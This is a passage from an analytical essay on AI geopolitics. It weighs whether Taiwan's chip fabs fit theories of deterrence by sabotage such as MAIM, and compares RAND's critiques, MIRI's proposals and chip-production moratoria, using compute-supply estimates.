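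An attack would also be an unreliable way for China to gain an advantage in computing power. The United States would still have its existing chips, and factories in Arizona and South Korea could supply more, while China would lose some of its own supply. The harm to China would be great enough that a Chinese leader would want much better odds of success. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage.

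The last variable is the most worrying in Taiwan's case, because China and the United States have a reason to fight there that has nothing to do with AI. If Beijing thought a war was coming anyway, it would only have to decide whether to fight while America still depended on Taiwan's fabs. AI could then affect when a war started, even if it could not cause one.

Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests that the leader in AI may be more dangerous than the follower, which is somewhat reassuring about China. In the game Intelligence Rising, however, the follower was usually the one that attacked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that writers on the subject differ dramatically over how likely a preventive conflict is. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate deserves more weight than the game's results because they considered real constraints more carefully than a short game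 can. But their estimate covers preventive wars over AGI in general, and AI would be only one of several motives for a war over Taiwan.

### A threat that Beijing might partly welcome

A threat deters only if its target wants to avoid the result. McKinney and Harris aimed their proposed threat at Chinese industry as a whole, and it still works there. In AI, however, the country making the threat would lose more computing power than China if the threat were carried out.

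The threat matters most if Beijing hopes to capture working fabs. Its strength then depends on what those fabs would be worth to China:

*deterrent effect of the threat = chance that Washington would carry it out × value to China of working fabs*

Threatening to destroy the plants would add little deterrence if Beijing already expected foreign suppliers to abandon them, because it would then expect to gain little by capturing them. The threat would matter more if Beijing expected the suppliers' embargo to collapse, since the plants would then be worth much more to it. In either case, a successful invasion could cut off American developers from Taiwan's chips, and destroying the fabs would not prevent that loss.

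Destroying the fabs could help Beijing even in a war it lost. Suppose Chinese troops landed, American forces destroyed the fabs as a precaution, and the invasion then failed. The United States would have cut off its own chip supply, when the fabs might otherwise have resumed production within months or a few years. A plan to destroy them automatically when an invasion began would be especially risky, because Beijing could then slow American AI by invading, even if it failed to conquer the island. China would still suffer losses in the war.

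American planners should therefore avoid suggesting that Taiwan's chip production would end at the first sign of an invasion. They could reduce Beijing's incentive more safely by making the chip supply harder to cut. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones, so that an attack on any one site would achieve less. Clark applies the same reasoning to supply chains. For chips, that means having packaging plants, spare parts and trained engineers outside Taiwan, as well as fabs.

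These measures work slowly, and Beijing can follow the construction schedule. If it thought the United States was two years from independence from Taiwan's fabs and three years from AGI, those first two years could be the most dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests also reducing the pressure by convincing rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to dominate them. It would be hard to prove that such a promise was sincere, but the promise would address the fear behind a preventive attack, whereas a threat against the fabs could confirm that fear.

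## Do Taiwan's fabs fit theories of deterrence by sabotage?

Taiwan's fabs fit these theories badly. To deter a rival's AI project, a state has to be able to stop that project in time. Losing the fabs would slow every AI developer in the world, and the effect would take months to build up. The fabs fit better into proposals for agreed limits on chip production, because a working fab is very hard to hide.

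### The theory of mutual sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known of these theories, concerns a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think its rivals would fear for their survival, because the state could use the AI to dominate them if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore disable the project early, and a state that expected this would not try for a monopoly.

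In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that what they call intelligence recursion, AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves, is especially worth deterring. They think a country could use it to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, so they are little reassured that Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones.

The expected response is a ladder of increasingly severe actions: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities that need not involve AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing what states would do and don't advocate attacks. They want governments to make the ladder clearer so that a state can see what it risks and stop while the damage is small.

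MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before the event it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, since a state that expects to lose its project has a reason not to start it.

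Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into steps and puts a probability on each:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

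Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it probably will not happen.

### Where the fabs come in

Fabs appear on the ladder only once, where Hendrycks and colleagues name "AI chip fabrication facilities" among the possible targets of covert sabotage. The physical attacks on the higher rung are against data centres. The paper discusses Taiwan separately, as a weakness that the United States should reduce by building fabs at home. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years", but did not mention Taiwan there.

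The advice to build fabs at home is in slight tension with the rest of the theory. MAIM depends on each side's AI remaining vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. A second source of chips in Arizona is a form of protection, but a mild one, because American data centres would still be exposed. Beijing would have much more reason to object to a data centre in a bunker than to the Arizona fabs.

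Fab denial is meant to thwart a conqueror, so it makes sense only during a war over Taiwan, whether or not anyone is close to superintelligence. Preventive sabotage under MAIM would happen before any war, to stop a rival's AI project. An army could wreck the same fab for either reason, but other governments would draw very different conclusions about what that army would do next.

Preventive sabotage of Taiwan's fabs would also be much more useful to China than to the United States, because American developers depend on them more than Chinese developers do. The equivalent attack for the United States would be on SMIC, which would mean striking the territory of a nuclear power.

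### A fab and a data centre as targets

Data centres are the main physical targets in MAIM. The table compares a strike on one of them with the loss of all Taiwan's fabs.

| | Strike on a data centre | Loss of Taiwan's fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Work at the site stops at once | Deliveries dry up over weeks, and existing chips keep running |
| Singling out one project | Possible if the attacker knows where the project runs | Impossible |
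| Harm to the attacker's own side | Little, apart from retaliation | Less computing power and a deep recession |
| Harm to third parties | Other customers of the same site | Every country that uses advanced chips |
| Reversibility | The owner can buy new chips and rebuild | Matching the old output takes five to ten years |
| Clarity as a signal | Fairly clear | Confused by the older dispute over Taiwan |

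A data centre is replaceable only because fabs are still making chips. In 2026, US-aligned developers received about 30 million H100-equivalents, so a site with one million held about 12 days' supply. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the same developers might receive 4.5 million in the following year, and replacing that site would take nearly three months' supply. Each remaining data centre would become more valuable and a more tempting target.

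The harm to third parties weakens the moral case for sabotaging the fabs. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a proportionate response to a rival's bid for complete power. That defense is easier to accept for an attack on one company's computers than for one that cuts off chips to carmakers and hospitals in countries with no superintelligence project.

Attacking the fabs would also be a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, if talking fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. For this to work, the rival has to understand why the attack happened. Beijing has wanted control of Taiwan for decades, so if its forces stopped the fabs, Washington would probably conclude that an invasion had begun and would be unlikely to respond by pausing an AI training run. A blockade that Beijing openly linked to a demand about AI would be clearer and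 easier to reverse, but American officials would still suspect that the demand was a pretext.

### A breakthrough three months away

Suppose that in January 2027 Beijing learns that an American company will start intelligence recursion at the end of March, using chips it already owns. If Taiwan's fabs stopped that day, the company could still go ahead as planned and might finish on time.

An extreme version of the case gives an upper limit on the delay. Assume that the project uses every chip that US-aligned developers own, 45 million H100-equivalents, and had been counting on 4 million more each month. Over three months it would have had 51 million on average, which is 153 million chip-months of work (a chip-month is one H100-equivalent running for a month). If no more chips arrive, the same work takes:

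*153 million chip-months ÷ 45 million chips = 3.4 months*

So the delay is 12 days at most. In practice it would be shorter, because chips that had already left Taiwan would keep arriving for several weeks. The company could also make up the shortfall by taking chips away from its customers.

The delay is much longer if the breakthrough is further away. The table shows the same calculation using the middle case for a three-year loss of Taiwan's plants, in which American supply recovers slowly and then stays at its 2029 level.

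| Breakthrough expected in | Delay from losing the fabs |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Less than 2 weeks |
| 1 year | About 5 months |
| 3 years | More than 3 years |

Better methods would shorten the longer delays, and the calculation treats many companies' chips as belonging to one project, but the pattern doesn't depend on these details. Stopping the fabs would meet Delaney's test of a six-month delay only if the breakthrough were at least a year away. It would therefore no longer work once a rival was close enough to justify an emergency response.

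If a Chinese project were three months from success, Washington could order an end to the computing that Chinese developers rent abroad, which would take effect faster than destroying TSMC. The order would harm few outsiders, and Washington could cancel it if Beijing agreed to stop the project. Neither the order nor destroying TSMC would stop a project that ran entirely on chips inside China.

### Red lines and hidden projects

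RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published one of the earliest critiques of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researchers warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress might lead states to attack too early. Other critics have asked what would trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, argues that recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Delaney adds that the United States could increase its computing power so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

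Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help would be a clear enough red line. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

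This answer is reasonable for data centres but less convincing for fabs, because a threat to stop chip production has to take effect long before recursion begins. Beijing could set an earlier limit, based on computing power, which would be easy to state. But American companies buy chips to serve ordinary customers as well as for research. With any limit low enough to give Beijing several years' warning, normal business growth would count as a hostile act. The companies may already have passed such a limit.

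Governments may also be unable to see what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that AGI might emerge without a distinct moment that outsiders could observe. It still recommends that Washington run a war game on whether, and by what means, American intervention could keep China from reaching AGI.

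Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They want governments to reduce it with inspections and with technology that confirms where chips are. They think the threat of sabotage would push reluctant states to accept such measures.

Fabs are easy to observe, but a government can learn almost nothing from watching them about what a developer is doing with the chips. An attacker would not need to find a dangerous project, because losing the fabs would slow all projects, including secret ones. This could make matters worse, since a frightened government that could not locate a project might attack the fabs because it knew where they were, even though its evidence would then be weakest.

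### Would anyone believe the threat?

RAND's strongest objection is about the credibility of the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the 2025 commentary, repeats the argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the strike. Rehman and his colleagues had also argued, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well continue.

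Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if the rival continues. Protecting a project takes money and effort that would otherwise go into research, and refusing every demand for openness would reveal the rival's intentions. Large AI data centres are also hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. They do not believe that a state would continue at any cost once it understood the likely response.

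China would have little difficulty attacking Taiwan's most advanced fabs, which occupy a few sites on a nearby island, with none on American soil. The argument that a country loses as much by stopping an AI project as by being attacked also fails here. Stopping would lose the United States one project, whereas losing Taiwan's fabs would damage most of American industry. In theory, threatening the fabs would therefore be a better deterrent than threatening data centres.

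The weakness of a Chinese threat to the fabs is that Washington would have to believe Beijing was willing to accept a recession, a setback to Chinese AI and probably a war to stop a project whose existence it might not be able to prove. American planners have more reason to fear losing the fabs in an invasion that Beijing launched for political reasons than in an attack meant to enforce a limit on AI.

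RAND's researchers also emphasise the danger of escalation. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger, and that a known ladder of responses is safer than improvised attacks. RAND's researchers do seem to underrate how tense a race would be without MAIM. But a ladder helps only if its steps are small, and there is no small step between quietly interfering with a fab and attacking Taiwan, which could start a war between the United States and China.

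### Would the attacks spread to other fabs?

If Taiwan's fabs were gone, the remaining ones would matter more. Arizona would make most of the new processors for US-aligned developers, South Korea would make most of their memory, and SMIC would make nearly all of China's processors. The table starts from the middle case for the end of 2029 and removes more fabs at the start of the war. Because an AI chip needs both a processor and memory, losing either Arizona or South Korea would leave US-aligned developers with little beyond the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents already on their way.

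| Fabs lost | US-aligned stock (millions) | Chinese stock (millions) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan only | 65 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Taiwan, and Arizona or Korea | 48 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Taiwan and mainland China | 65 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| All of them | 48 | 3.5 | 13.7 |

If both sides destroyed every important fab, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be about the same as before the war. Both would have far less than they had planned, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Losing the mainland's fabs would hurt China's position much more than losing the Arizona fabs would hurt America's, because China starts with so few chips. Considering only AI, Beijing has good reason not to start a series of attacks on fabs.

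Worryingly, Washington would have the opposite incentive, because stopping SMIC would more than double the American advantage. But the United States could get part of this gain without an attack, by keeping foreign parts and service engineers away from Chinese fabs. The extra gain from bombing would be small next to the risk of nuclear war.

Beijing would face similar dangers in striking Phoenix, which is on American soil, or South Korea, an American ally that hosts American troops. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem "less outlandish" if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States, which supports the idea that war weakens such restraint.

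What happened next could also depend on who destroyed Taiwan's fabs. Beijing would probably treat an American strike on TSMC as an attack on Chinese territory and might see Arizona's fabs as a fitting target for retaliation. It would have less of an excuse to retaliate if Taiwan's government had disabled the plants. Covert interference with plants elsewhere seems fairly likely in a long war. Open attacks on the mainland or Arizona seem unlikely unless the United States and China were already striking each other's homelands.

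### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States spread out its AI infrastructure, build spare capacity and prepare society for accidents and misuse.

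His proposal depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. It might help with chemistry years before it could help much with military strategy, and no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Rivals will have less reason to panic if he is right, but a promise of restraint will be much harder to keep if AI improves itself as quickly as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

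Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, develop a related idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and would prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. The goal is to avoid disaster and keep the country's choices open, whoever gets to AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

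These strategies suit chip supply better than MAIM does. Fabs are harder to duplicate than data centres, so their concentration in Taiwan is the most obvious weakness in America's AI industry. Beijing can exploit that weakness without threatening any particular AI project. Expanding chip production elsewhere would slowly reduce it without threatening China.

A mutual promise not to attack AI infrastructure would be harder to apply to Taiwan. Beijing would have to accept limits on its actions in territory it claims, but excluding TSMC would leave America's largest vulnerability uncovered. Washington could also hardly ask China to spare the fabs while American strategists were talking about destroying them.

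### How quickly a state could break out

MIRI's researchers have their own version of deterrence by sabotage. In a 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which countries keep their AI weak because they expect rivals to interfere with anything stronger. The ladder includes cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or AI chip supply chains. Whether the arrangement lasts depends on breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level:

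*time to detect the project + time to stop it < breakout time*

In the three-month example, destroying the fabs fails this condition even if detection is instant, because the existing chips can finish the work. But having fewer fabs would make the condition easier to meet in future. If countries owned fewer chips and could not quickly make more, a secret project would take longer and rival countries would have more time to find it. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest that countries could dismantle data centres or chip plants and let others check. They compare this to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which countries destroyed some of their own warships.

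Barnett and Scher are uncertain whether a Threat of Sabotage world would be stable, partly because sabotage might stop working as each side learned to defend against known methods. Fabs have a different problem because an attacker can destroy them only once. After that, the attacker has nothing left to threaten, and the other side has less reason to hold back. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in a Threat of Sabotage world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They would prefer an international agreement that let governments halt dangerous AI development together.

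### Limits by agreement

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, another MIRI paper, outlines a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Inspectors would only have to confirm that a few dozen advanced fabs are not working, rather than judge whether a piece of software is dangerous. Governments can confirm this from satellite images and records of electricity use. According to the paper, there is no technical obstacle to verifying a shutdown or watching for new fabs, but methods for checking that a working fab makes only permitted chips, or no more than a fixed number, would need more development.

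A pause works only if it comes before the world has made enough chips for dangerous AI. The paper suggests that a pause this early could delay such AI by decades. The paper, published in 2025, cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years. Computing power grew about eightfold in 2025 and 2026, so much of the time for an early pause has gone. A pause that began now would also need rules for existing chips.

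The paper mentions that a state could impose a moratorium by itself as a last resort, and suggests that this possibility might encourage rivals to agree to one. A moratorium imposed by one state would be a form of sabotage rather than an agreed limit. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would also leave it badly incomplete, because SMIC would keep making chips. An agreement could also cover SMIC, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American plants, and could allow production to resume.

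Each side's incentive to agree would depend on the terms. If all production stopped at the end of 2026 and chips wore out at the same rate everywhere, US-aligned developers would keep their advantage of about 13 to one, so China would have little reason to accept. If each side could instead add 3 million H100-equivalents a year, US-aligned developers would have 54 million after three years and China 12.5 million, a ratio of 4.3 to one. That lead would be smaller than in the middle case for losing Taiwan's fabs altogether, so Washington would have little reason to accept an equal quota unless it was seriously worried about AI itself.

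NIPP, an American defence think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI. It argues that governments can count and cap weapons but not a general-purpose technology, and that China would gain by slowing others while it sped up. The argument about counting is strong for software but weak for fabs, which are few, enormous and very expensive. The worry about cheating is harder to dismiss, because inspecting fabs would not reveal chips already hidden, and smuggling makes even the size of China's present stock uncertain.

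No such agreement is close. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of any AI arms control deal between the United States and China. CNAS is slightly more hopeful about diplomacy because the two countries' leaders agreed in May to further talks on AI. But a limit on chip production would also need the consent of Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies depend on the plants that would have to close.
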